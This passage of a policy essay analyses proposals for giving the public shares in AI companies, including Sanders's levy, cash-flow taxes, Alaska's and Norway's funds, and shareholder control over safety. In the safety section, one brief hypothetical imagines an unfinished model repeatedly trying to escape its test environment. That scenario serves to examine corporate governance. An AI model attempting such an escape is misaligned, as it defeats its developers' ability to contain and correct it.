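The last row includes Alphabet because Google DeepMind has no market price of its own. This overstates the payment from frontier AI, since most of Alphabet's value probably comes from search, advertising and cloud computing.

Sanders's payment is about 112 times what OpenAI's 5% would bring at November's valuation. The difference comes about equally from the size of his stake, which is ten times as large, and the value of the companies he would cover, which are worth about eleven times as much as OpenAI. A 50% stake in OpenAI alone would pay each American only $92 a year.

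OpenAI's valuation is also provisional, because the company was still trying to complete its funding round on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

### Nearly $20,000 for every child

Mallaby gives a much larger figure in his podcast with Patterson. If the government took 5% of the twelve biggest AI companies, including Apple, and divided it among Americans under 18, each child would get a bit under $20,000.

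The US has about 73 million children, so the twelve companies would need to be worth about $28 trillion in total, an average of $2.3 trillion each. That is plausible for very large companies. Nvidia was worth $4.24 trillion in March, according to Polora's *America's most valuable company from 2013 to 2026* (2026).

Mallaby's arithmetic is correct, but his figure is a one-time payment to each child. If a fund held the same shares for all Americans and paid out 5% of their value each year, each person would get about $206 a year. Mallaby thinks even $20,000 is too little for someone whose career prospects AI has badly damaged. A newborn's share would grow to about $46,000 by age 18 if it earned 5% a year above inflation, which is less than a typical full-time worker earns in a year.

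Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours using shares in AI companies to fund Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, according to a Semafor report cited by Fortune (2026). If both plans used the same shares, Bessent's would give each child much more than Lutnick's, but their parents would receive nothing.

### Where the cash would come from

Owning $7 trillion of shares would not by itself give the fund cash to distribute. Sanders expects company dividends to cover the payments. Large US companies pay annual dividends averaging a little over 1% of their share price. At 1%, the fund would collect $70 billion a year, enough for $206 per person, or a fifth of what Sanders's office suggests.

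Many AI companies pay no dividend. Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), but Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for that half-year at only $3.9 billion. If Anthropic kept up that pace for a full year and paid out every dollar, the public's half would come to $11 per person. A payout of 5% of the value of that half, at the early December share price, would be about $118 per person.

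Anthropic also reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but much of that was a one-off charge. The bigger obstacle to a dividend is the roughly $800 billion it has committed to spend on compute. A commission with half the votes could press for dividends anyway, but the company would have less money for chips.

The fund could also sell shares, since the bill seems to forbid only payouts that require a sale. Suppose the fund received no dividends and sold 5% of its remaining shares every year. If share prices rose by about 5% a year, the payments would hold steady, but the public's stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty, ignoring new share issues and buybacks. Unless AI companies start paying large dividends, Sanders's fund can't make the full payout and still keep half of the votes over time.

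Rebecca Patterson worries that a government sale would signal a loss of confidence and push down the share price, hurting the company and its remaining shareholders. Her colleague Jonathan Hillman thinks the effect might be milder if a fund with some protection from politics sold small amounts occasionally. A published schedule would probably help too, since investors learn little from a sale they already expected. Even then, raising $350 billion a year would mean selling roughly four times as much stock as Anthropic did in its record-breaking listing, though the fund could spread its sales over many companies.

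Borrowing would let the government pay people without selling its shares. The US already runs a budget deficit of around 6% of GDP, according to Patterson, and another $350 billion would add about one percentage point. Citizens would gain only if the shares rose in value by more than the interest on the debt. Norway didn't face this problem because its oil brought in cash every year.

### A tax that works like a share

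Leddy reports that Sanders told the Senate he would tax companies' stock rather than their profits, because the stock is "far more valuable". Stock is worth more than one year's profits because owners expect cash from it over many years, so a permanent tax on that cash could be worth just as much.

Such a tax would apply to a company's net cash flow, which is the money it takes in minus everything it spends, including on new data centres. In years when the company spent more than it took in, the government would pay the company the same percentage of the shortfall.

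Suppose a project costs $100 this year and brings in $150 next year if it succeeds, or $60 if it fails. The table compares a 20% cash-flow tax with a 20% non-voting share that the government buys at cost.

| | Whole project | Owners after the tax | Government with the tax | Government with the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | −$100 | −$80 | −$20 | −$20 |
| Next year, if it succeeds | $150 | $120 | $30 | $30 |
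| Next year, if it fails | $60 | $48 | $12 | $12 |

The last two columns are identical. The government puts up a fifth of the money and takes a fifth of whatever comes back.

In 1944 the economists Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave argued that an income tax can encourage people to take risks if the government also shares their losses. In the example, owners who were willing to risk $100 now have only $80 at stake. They can expand the project to $125, of which the government covers $25. They then put in $100 and get back $150 or $60, exactly as they would without the tax. The government gets back $37.50 or $15 on its $25.

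So a cash-flow tax on ordinary investments earns the public only what it could have earned by borrowing money to buy shares. The public gets something for free only when the owners can't expand a project at the same rate of profit. For instance, if OpenAI had a uniquely profitable position in its market, its owners couldn't create another quarter of that position, so the tax would take a fifth of their extra profit, which economists call a rent. Anyone who thinks AI developers will earn enormous rents has a good reason to want either the tax or the shares.

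In practice, a gift of shares immediately transfers part of a company's existing value, and the fund could sell those shares the next day. A cash-flow tax can also capture existing value if Congress gives companies no credit for investments made before the tax began, but the money arrives only when a company takes in more than it spends. Given its compute commitments, Anthropic might spend more than it takes in for years, and the Treasury would then have to pay it.

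Congress would probably refuse to do that. Under current law, companies that lose money generally get no refund. They can deduct their losses from later profits, but a company that fails never has any. The government therefore shares in companies' gains more than in their losses, which discourages the risky investments that Domar and Musgrave thought a tax could encourage. If the government instead bought a share at the market price, it could lose everything it paid. A donated share could also become worthless, but the government would have spent nothing on it.

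Companies can also avoid a tax by recording profits abroad, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that it is harder to keep profits from a shareholder this way. Minority shareholders can still lose profits through similar transfers. Someone who controlled both a developer and a data-centre business could make the developer overpay for computing, moving profit to a business in which the public had no stake.

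The comparison with a tax works only for non-voting shares, because a government that pays for part of a project through the tax system doesn't get a vote on how to run it.

### Public finance when wages shrink

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider both approaches in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), their options include sovereign wealth funds, windfall clauses, and taxes on consumption, capital, rents, compute and tokens.

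Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, which would stop working if AI did most of the work. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing tokens, reproduces Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of national income:

maximum labour tax revenue = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much people's taxable earnings shrink when the tax on them rises. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, labour taxes can raise at most 46% of national income. That maximum falls to 18% if capital receives 80%, and to 5% if it receives 95%.

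Korinek and Lockwood therefore distinguish two stages. At first, governments could rely more on consumption taxes, which also reach people who live off their investments. In a later and much more extreme stage, AI systems would produce most of the income, and governments would have to decide how much of that AI capital to "harvest".

A public fund has to make the same decision when it sets its payout rate. If two funds started with the same AI shares, one that paid out 10% a year would at first give people twice as much as one that paid out 5%. After about thirteen years, the 5% fund would pay more each year because it had kept more of its capital. The wait would be the same whether the shares did well or badly, since both funds would earn the same return on what they kept. But someone who lost a job this year might reasonably prefer the larger payments now.

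Economists also disagree about whether to tax AI specifically or all capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models both taxes, with the government sharing the proceeds equally among everyone. In the short run, the AI tax can reduce inequality more, because the paper assumes that people own AI even more unequally than they own capital in general. But this advantage depends on AI's owners keeping the gains.

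### If AI shares soar or crash

The next table shows how the yearly payments would change if every AI company rose or fell in value together, assuming the fund could raise the cash.

| | Sanders's fund | 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 5% of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current values | $1,030 | $23 | $9 |
| Values rise tenfold | $10,300 | $228 | $92 |
| Values fall by 80% | $206 | $5 | $2 |

If values rose tenfold, Sanders's fund would pay a family of four about $41,000 a year. The companies it covers would then be worth $140 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. Investors would pay such prices only if they expected AI to earn extraordinary profits, perhaps by doing much of the work people do now. So the payments would be largest when people most needed them, which is the purpose of holding the stake as a hedge. But a 5% stake in the three developers would still bring each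 person only $228.

A fall of 80% would be close to that of the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares, which fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to regain its peak. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) compares the AI boom with that one, and with the booms in American canals in the 1830s and British railways in the 1840s. According to Legis1, it cites research from the Bank for International Settlements suggesting that significant market falls have followed such booms.

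Under the Sanders bill, the payment depends on the fund's average value over a single year, so a crash would cut people's income almost immediately. Averaging over five years would make payments fall more gradually. If the fund had been worth $7 trillion for several years and then lost 80%, the first payment after the crash would be about $865 instead of $206. But paying it would use up 21% of what was left in the fund, leaving it with fewer shares if prices recovered.

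Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market show how much the payments could vary. The company lost nearly $500 billion in value in four trading days and fell below its starting price of $83, according to *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026). By 3 December the price had recovered to about $120. Half of Anthropic would support a yearly payment of $82 per person at the lower price and $118 at the higher one. Averaging the share price over a year would smooth out swings this short, but not a lasting crash.

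### If AI's users keep the gains

AI could also transform the economy without making its developers very rich. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 2% of the value that new technology created in the US after 1948. Nearly all the rest went to the people and businesses that used it.

Suppose AI adds $3 trillion a year to American incomes, roughly a tenth of the current total. If the companies in Sanders's fund earned 30% of that as profit and paid it all out, the public's half would come to $1,320 per person a year. If they earned only 2%, it would come to $88.

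AI developers may keep more of the value they create than past innovators did, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Investors who value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion must expect it to keep much of that value. But they seem to expect even more from its suppliers. In March, Nvidia was worth more than the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the first table, although those companies are Nvidia's customers or depend on others who are.

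Small payments wouldn't matter much if the gains reached people as cheaper medicine, legal advice and software. They would be a much bigger problem if, say, an insurance company replaced half its staff with cheap AI and kept the savings. The staff would lose their wages, the insurer's shareholders would gain, and a fund that held only AI shares would receive almost nothing.

Sanders's levy covers chipmakers and data centres as well as developers, so his fund would still profit if the gains went to AI's suppliers, but not if they went to the insurer. A tax on all corporate profits would capture some of the insurer's gains, and so would the fund Bruenig proposed, which would own part of every large company. The case for owning AI companies in particular therefore seems weaker than the case for owning part of every large company.

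### Too many eggs in one industry

If AI shares fell 80%, a fund that held only AI shares would lose 80% of its value, while a fund with a quarter of its money in AI would lose 20% if its other shares held their value.

Stan reports that the main US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed because investors were worried about AI. A broad American fund already depends heavily on AI, and a global one would be somewhat safer.

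Owning shares in many AI companies instead of one protects the public against backing the wrong developer. It offers less protection against a slump in the whole industry, because the companies depend on each other. Anthropic's $800 billion of compute commitments are future income for the companies that supply it. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Sanders's fund would lose money on its Anthropic shares and on its shares in the suppliers. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic and own part of it, would lose sales and some of the value of their Anthropic shares.

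People whose jobs AI threatens have a reason to own more AI shares than an ordinary investor would. That supports adding some AI shares to a broad fund, not holding only AI shares. If the law allowed it, Sanders's commission could diversify by selling some AI shares and buying others, but each sale would reduce the public's votes.

### People outside the United States

The Sanders bill says the wealth AI generates "must benefit humanity", but it would send the payments to "the American people", who make up about 4% of the world's population. If the fund divided the same $350 billion among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $42 a year.

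Some people abroad may need a hedge against AI more than Americans do. When an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, Filipino workers lose their jobs. The bank keeps some of the money it used to spend on the call centre and pays some to an AI company, and an American fund would pass part of that company's profits to Americans.

Foreign shareholders in the companies would fund some of the payments to Americans. If Norway's sovereign wealth fund owned its usual 1.5% of the $14 trillion of companies Sanders wants to cover, his levy would cost it about $105 billion, or nearly $19,000 for each Norwegian. An American receiving $1,030 a year would take about eighteen years to collect that much.

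Other governments can tax the AI services that their residents buy, and rich governments can buy shares, as Norway and Singapore have done. Poor countries have little money to invest and few big customers to tax. Congress could share some of the payout with them. If it gave a tenth of the $350 billion to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each American would lose $103 a year, and each recipient would gain about $44, or at least two weeks' income. Neither Sanders's bill nor OpenAI's proposed fund provides for this.

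## Whether dividends from public wealth stay broad and lasting

Alaska has paid almost every resident an equal yearly dividend since 1982. The 2026 payment was $1,200, close to the $1,030 that Sanders's fund might pay each American. His office's summary of his Senate bill mentions Alaska as a precedent. The dividend still reaches nearly everyone, but for the past decade Alaska's politicians have usually paid much less than the state's formula called for.

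### How oil money became a dividend

Oil companies pay Alaska a royalty, a share of the value of the oil they pump from state land. In 1969 the state auctioned drilling rights on its North Slope for $900 million, about three times its annual budget, and the legislature soon spent it all. Much more oil money was coming. In 1976 Alaskans voted by 75,588 to 38,518 to put at least a quarter of royalties and similar mineral income into a Permanent Fund, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*.

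Alaska also taxes oil companies, so the required deposit was only about a tenth of its total oil revenue, the economist Scott Goldsmith writes in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (2010). The first deposit was $734,000. By June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). Royalties added $535 million that fiscal year, while the fund's investments earned $10.1 billion.

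The Alaska Permanent Fund has two accounts. Royalties go into the principal, which the state constitution forbids anyone to spend. Interest, company dividends, rent and profits from asset sales go into an earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority vote, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *FAQs & Helpful Information*. The citizen dividend comes from this reserve.

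Governor Jay Hammond originally wanted to pay people more the longer they had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court ruled that this treated newer residents unequally, so the legislature chose equal payments for adults and children who had lived there for at least a year. The formula had three steps:

1. Take 21% of the fund's total net income over the past five years, which is slightly more than one average year's income.
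2. Set half of that aside for dividends.
3. Divide it equally among everyone eligible.

In 2016 the formula produced about $1.36 billion, which implies that the fund had earned about $13 billion in five years. But oil prices had collapsed and the state was running a large deficit. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, and each person received $1,022. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the veto "by far" the most difficult decision of his governorship but said it was necessary for future dividends.

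A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 vote had exempted the fund's income from the Alaska constitution's general ban on reserving revenue for a particular purpose. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, Justice Winfree (2017) wrote for the court that the exemption covered only the money going into the fund. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it. The ruling still stands, though McGee (2020), in *Did the Alaska Supreme Court Get it Right in its Decision*, argues that the court gave the word "provided" in the amendment an unusual meaning that voters probably didn't have in mind.

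### A payment to bargain over

The table shows the dividend in selected years before and after the veto.

| Year | Payment per person | How the state set it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
| 2017 | $1,100 | Legislature |
| 2022 | $3,284, including energy relief | Legislature |
| 2023 | $1,312 | Legislature |
| 2024 | $1,702, including energy relief | Legislature |
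| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 of energy relief | Legislature |

Alaska's 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900, roughly what the old formula would have given. Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) notes that since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. The 2026 payment fits that pattern. But elections aren't the only reason for larger dividends. In 2024, lawmakers also had surplus oil revenue to distribute, according to Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024).

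In 2018 Alaska's legislature adopted a rule that limits total withdrawals to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the average was $79.9 billion and the limit $4.0 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). But the rule doesn't divide the money between dividends and public services. The 2026 dividend of $1,200 had nearly 600,000 recipients, according to The Cordova Times' *$1,200 PFDs coming beginning Oct. 1* (2026), so it cost about $720 million, or 18% of the limit. Under the old formula, half of the income available for distribution went to dividends.

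The fund now supplies about two-thirds of Alaska's annual revenue, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and health care unless the state raises taxes. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980, when oil money was plentiful. Cutting the dividend takes a larger share of income from poorer families. A cut of $1,000 per person costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10% of a $40,000 income but only 1% of a $400,000 income. Keithley (2026) makes a similar case for protecting the dividend in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, arguing that using it to pay for government falls hardest on middle- and lower-income families.

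The payout rule hasn't fully protected the fund either. Withdrawals exceeded earnings in four of the five years to June 2023, and outside observers warned that the spendable account could be empty within four years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money losing year*. Strong markets have since helped, and in June 2026 the account held $10.6 billion of realised earnings on top of the next year's withdrawal. But the legislature had skipped a transfer of about $1.5 billion that would have protected the principal against inflation. The fund's trustees want to merge the principal and the spendable account and limit withdrawals from the combined fund, so that inflation protection no longer depends on a yearly vote.

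### What the payments did for Alaskans

Critics in 1982 feared that Alaska's dividend would make people stop working. This is hard to test because everyone in the state gets the dividend, which leaves no comparison group there. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) built a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mix of other states that resembled Alaska before the dividend began. For employment, the mix included Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

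Between 1982 and 2014, the share of Alaskans in work averaged 0.1 percentage points above the share in the synthetic state. The share in part-time work was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17%. Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times, pretending that the dividend had begun in another state or another year. About 94% of these tests produced a bigger employment effect than the real dividend, as one would expect if the dividend had no effect. Only 2% produced a bigger effect on part-time work.

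The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 3.3, so the result rules out a collapse in employment but not a modest fall. Part-time work may have increased because some people cut their hours or because others took a part-time job instead of none. Married women account for much of the increase.

Jones and Marinescu think two effects roughly cancelled out. Studies of lottery winners suggest the extra income alone should have reduced employment by 1.7 points. But Alaskans also spent the money locally, and research on other spending suggests this should have raised employment by 1.0 point. The dividend may also be too small to make many people quit.

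The evidence on poverty is stronger. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, compared poverty rates with and without the dividend, using census records corrected for dividends that parents failed to report for their children. The dividend reduced the number of Alaskans below the US poverty line by 20% to 40%. It lowered the poverty rate among rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28% to less than 22%. Without it, up to 15% of children would have been poor instead of 10%. These estimates include only the direct effects on income, not any change in how much people worked. The effects have shrunk since 2000 because the dividend hasn't kept up with inflation.

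The dividend did much less to reduce inequality. Berman finds that it lowered Alaska's Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it, by only 0.02. Kozminski and Baek (2017), in *Can an oil-rich economy reduce its income inequality?*, analysed yearly data from 1963 to 2012 and concluded that dividends made inequality worse. That could happen if richer families saved and invested their dividends while poorer families had to spend theirs. But inequality was rising across the US in the same decades, and a statistical study of a single state can't easily separate the dividend's effect from that trend. I put more weight on Berman's direct calculation, at least for the immediate effect.

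### Norway's spending rule

Norway's government puts all its net income from oil and gas into its sovereign wealth fund, which by law invests only abroad. Each year parliament transfers money back to cover the gap between other revenue and public spending. Norwegians receive their share as schools, hospitals, pensions and lower taxes rather than as cheques.

Since 2001 a guideline has limited these transfers to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated this return at 4% of the fund's value and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. At 3%, a fund worth 20 trillion kroner would support 600 billion kroner of spending a year. The government may spend more in a recession and less in a boom, and it can adjust spending gradually after a market crash.

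The guideline has held fairly well, although it is a political agreement that parliament could abandon at any time. Governments exceeded it in the early 2000s, after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic, but came back below it each time. The original 2026 budget included about 580 billion kroner from the fund, which is 2.8% of its value and roughly $10,000 per Norwegian.

Spending can still grow under a percentage rule. As the fund grew, the transfers rose from about 2% of Norway's economy outside oil and gas in 2001 to about 13% in 2026. If the fund lost a third of its value and didn't recover, a 3% transfer would also shrink by a third, and Norwegians would eventually have to accept higher taxes or fewer services.

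Anchorage economist Roger Marks questions Alaska's approach in *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (2017), arguing that Norway protected its savings without paying anyone a dividend. Norway could save all its oil income partly because it kept its income tax and value-added tax when the oil money arrived. Alaska gave up its income tax, so when oil prices fell, the dividend was one of the few large sums the state could draw on.

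### Iran and Mongolia

In December 2010 Iran's government sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had kept very low, and began paying people cash to compensate. Nearly the whole population signed up, and each person got 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the official exchange rate. The payments came to more than a quarter of a typical household's income, a far larger share than Alaska's dividend provides.

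In a 2018 paper, the economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found that the payments led to no overall fall in hours or in the share of people working, and to some increase among women and self-employed men. They followed the same individuals before and after the payments began, and compared those for whom the money was a larger or smaller share of income.

But the government had fixed the payment in rials. Prices rose by more than 30% in 2013 alone, after international sanctions tightened and the currency fell. The payments also cost more than the higher fuel prices brought in, and the government covered part of the gap by borrowing from the central bank, which probably made inflation worse. Within about a decade the payment had lost nearly nine-tenths of its purchasing power. By late 2020 it was worth less than $2 a month at market exchange rates. In 2022 the government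 replaced it with a larger payment that excluded the richest tenth of the population.

Inflation eroded Iranians' payments even though the public wanted to keep them. In 2014 the government asked better-off Iranians to give up their payments voluntarily, and about 73 million of some 77 million people applied to keep them. Politicians found it very hard to take the payments away, but they could let them lose value.

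Mongolia's politicians promised citizens mining money before the government had it. In the 2008 election, one main party offered every citizen 1 million tugrik, and the other offered 1.5 million, about $1,300. The country's largest new copper mine, Oyu Tolgoi, didn't start exporting until 2013. The two parties governed together and set up a Human Development Fund, which they financed partly with borrowing and with advances from mining companies.

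In 2011 the fund paid each citizen 21,000 tugrik a month, or about $17. For a population of 2.8 million, this cost about 700 billion tugrik a year, more than 5% of GDP. Spending on this scale pushed up inflation, which exceeded 10% by 2012. The universal payments ended around that year's election, and the next government returned to payments for children only. The debts had to be repaid from future mining income.

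Mongolia also gave its citizens shares in a state coal company, Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi. Shortly before the 2016 election, the government bought some of those shares back for cash. This suggests that putting shares in people's names doesn't prevent politicians from using them to win votes.

### Do recipients defend the fund or drain it?

Hammond expected the dividend to protect the Permanent Fund by creating "a militant ring of dividend recipients". If politicians raided the fund, every household would lose money and know whom to blame. Goldsmith agreed that without such a group, the fund could easily have fallen prey to special interests.

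The best evidence for this is a 1999 advisory vote. The governor asked Alaskans whether the state could use some of the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings to balance its budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation, and 83% voted no. The legislature already had the legal power to spend those earnings, but it left them almost untouched for years.

In 2010 Goldsmith thought no legislator would suggest a smaller dividend, for fear of losing "the next and all subsequent elections". Six years later Governor Walker cut it in half, and the legislature didn't override him. In 2018 Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore the full formula and repay what people had missed. He then vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, including a large part of the state university's budget, while pressing for a bigger dividend. The legislature never adopted the full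 formula for long-term use, but pressure from voters, which had once kept politicians away from the fund's earnings, now gave them a reason to take more out.

So recipients seem to defend their own payment, which doesn't always protect the fund. While Alaska had plenty of oil money, leaving the fund alone was the best way to keep dividends growing. Once the state needed the fund for its budget, a voter could get a bigger cheque by supporting larger withdrawals or cuts to services.

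Marks estimates that if Alaska had kept the $21 billion it had paid in dividends by 2016, the fund would have been about $80 billion larger in 2017. This assumes that legislators would have left the extra money alone, which Hammond doubted. The histories of other funds support both views. Norway's grew without a dividend, but Alberta's oil fund, which also paid no regular dividend, barely grew for many years, as the government stopped making regular deposits and put money into local projects and loans.

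These cases suggest that a dividend can help protect a fund but isn't necessary, and that it works badly as the only protection. Alaska's principal has survived mainly because the constitution bars spending it. Without that rule, voters who opposed a plan to draw on the fund in 1999 might have supported one that paid them directly.

### What carries over to AI shares

Alaska's dividend is about the size of the payment Sanders promises, so its effects on poverty and work are useful evidence. A yearly $1,000 would probably help poor families, especially those with several children, and cause few people to stop working. But it might create fewer jobs than Alaska's dividend does, because the Permanent Fund brings investment income from around the world into a small state, while an American fund would mostly move money around within the US economy. We also can't infer much from Alaska or Iran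 about how people would respond to a $10,000 payment after many of them had lost their jobs to AI.

Many Alaskans believed the state had wasted its first $900 million in oil money, but it got another chance because oil kept flowing. If Congress spent an AI fund in its first decade, it couldn't count on another transfer of the same size. Sanders's fund would receive most of its value at once, with some new shares later as companies grew or crossed his threshold.

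Alaska and Norway also used their funds to escape dependence on one industry. They turned oil, which runs out and varies in price, into shares, bonds and property around the world. Alaska's target for 2026 was to hold only 32% of its fund in listed shares. A fund that held only AI companies would still depend on one industry. It could diversify by selling some of its AI shares, but it would then have fewer votes in those companies.

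Alaska's royalties took nothing from private owners, whereas shareholders who lost half their equity to Sanders's levy would have a strong reason to campaign to get their shares back. Britain nationalised its steel industry in 1951, began selling it back within a few years, nationalised it again in 1967 and privatised it in 1988. A donated 5% stake would provoke less opposition, but fewer people would defend it, since hardly any voter would punish a politician for taking away the $9 a year that OpenAI's shares might bring.

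A percentage payout would avoid Iran's mistake, since payments would rise if inflation pushed up company profits and share prices. Mongolia's mistake would be harder to avoid. Sanders's office has already put the payment at more than $1,000, although many of the companies pay no dividends. If politicians campaigned on that amount and the cash didn't arrive, they would be tempted to borrow or sell shares faster than planned.

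Congress could not protect an AI fund as firmly as Alaska's constitution protects the principal of its fund. A later Congress can repeal any ordinary law, and a constitutional amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states. The payments would be as vulnerable to cuts as Alaska's have been since 2017, because Sanders's bill also requires a new vote on them every year. Alaska paid by formula for more than three decades before a deficit led its governor to cut the dividend. The US government already runs a large deficit, so an AI dividend would have to compete with other spending from its first year.

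## Whether owning shares gives the public a say over safety

Shareholders can collect dividends without doing anything, but they can make an AI developer safer only if they learn of a danger, have the right to act on it, have the expertise and will to use that right, and get the company to comply.

### From a share to safer conduct

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in June, but in March its engineers notice that the unfinished model keeps trying to get out of the closed system where they test it.

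An ordinary shareholder probably wouldn't learn about a safety problem in time, because companies rarely publish test results for unfinished models. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement. But a 2025 amendment mostly limits them to formal documents like board minutes, and if the company refuses, they have to go to court. A director would learn more, but only if managers told the board.

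A shareholder who did find out still couldn't order a delay. Delaware law puts directors in charge of running a company, so most shareholder resolutions are only advisory. The shareholder would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Founders can outvote everyone else at the parent companies of xAI and Google DeepMind. At Anthropic, the co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes, and control passes to a trust if enough of them leave. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints the board.

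Directors also owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders. At an ordinary company such as Alphabet, a government nominee could vote for a delay because an accident might ruin the company, and courts rarely second-guess that kind of judgement. The nominee would find it harder to defend a delay that they admitted would cost shareholders $50 billion and mainly protect people outside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the interests of other people the company affects, so a nominee there would have more freedom. Sanders's bill would give the public's directors similar freedom at every company it covers.

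A company can fail to comply with its owner even when the owner's rights are clear. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nobody disputed the board's right to dismiss him, but nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. An owner who tried to stop a valuable model could face the same resistance from staff, especially if they held shares.

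| The public's stake | How it would learn of a danger | What it could do | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | From public reports | Sell, or complain | It has no right to act |
| A few per cent of the votes | From public reports and meetings with managers | Propose resolutions and vote | Others can outvote or ignore it |
| A golden share | From whatever notice the company owes it | Block the decisions on its list | It hears too late, or the danger isn't on the list |
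| Half the votes, with directors | From board papers | Block board decisions, and win some votes | Its directors lack expertise or will, or the staff resist |

### Norway's votes and exclusions

Norway's sovereign wealth fund shows what a public owner can do with a small stake. It is not allowed to hold more than 10% of the votes in a listed company and usually has far less. It votes at more than 10,000 shareholder meetings a year and normally publishes how it plans to vote five days in advance so that other investors can see. Its managers also lobby companies in private. In 2023 they published what they expected of companies that use AI, including that boards understand the technology and take responsibility for its risks.

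The fund has often been on the losing side of shareholder votes at technology companies. In 2024 it backed a resolution asking Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed. Apple's board opposed the resolution, which got 37.5% of the vote. The fund also favours giving every share one vote, but shareholder proposals to do this at Alphabet typically get only about 30% of the vote because the founders oppose them.

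The fund voted against Elon Musk's Tesla pay packages in 2024 and 2025, but other shareholders approved both. After the first vote, Musk turned down a dinner invitation from the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, and made clear that the vote was the reason. An investor with 1% of a company can lobby its executives privately only if they agree to meet.

A resolution that fails can still have an effect, because a board may decide to publish a report if more than a third of its shareholders ask for one. But the Apple resolution was only a request for information, so it would not have changed what Apple built even if it had passed.

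The fund can also sell its shares in a company. An independent Council on Ethics recommends which companies to exclude, and the central bank, which manages the fund, decides. In 2022 the bank excluded Cognyte, an Israeli maker of surveillance software, because of the risk that it was contributing to serious human rights violations. In August 2025 it excluded Caterpillar because Israeli authorities were using the company's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully.

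Excluding a company keeps Norwegians from profiting from conduct they object to, but it is a weak way to change that conduct, because someone else buys the shares, the company loses no cash, and the fund loses its vote. Companies may still dislike the publicity. The fund excluded Walmart in 2006 over its treatment of workers and readmitted it in 2019, after the council found that the grounds no longer applied. A process that takes 13 years would be far too slow for dealing with a dangerous AI model.

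In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended ethical exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund while a commission reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which supplied cloud services to the Israeli government. These companies were among the fund's largest holdings, and selling them would have made it much less like the broad index fund that parliament wanted. The commission was due to report in autumn 2026 and parliament would then have to agree on new rules, so the suspension probably still held in December.

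The fund had excluded smaller companies for two decades without a crisis of this kind. Its threat to sell lost credibility when it applied to the companies that mattered most to its returns. A fund that owned only AI companies would have this problem with its first exclusion.

### The veto at U.S. Steel

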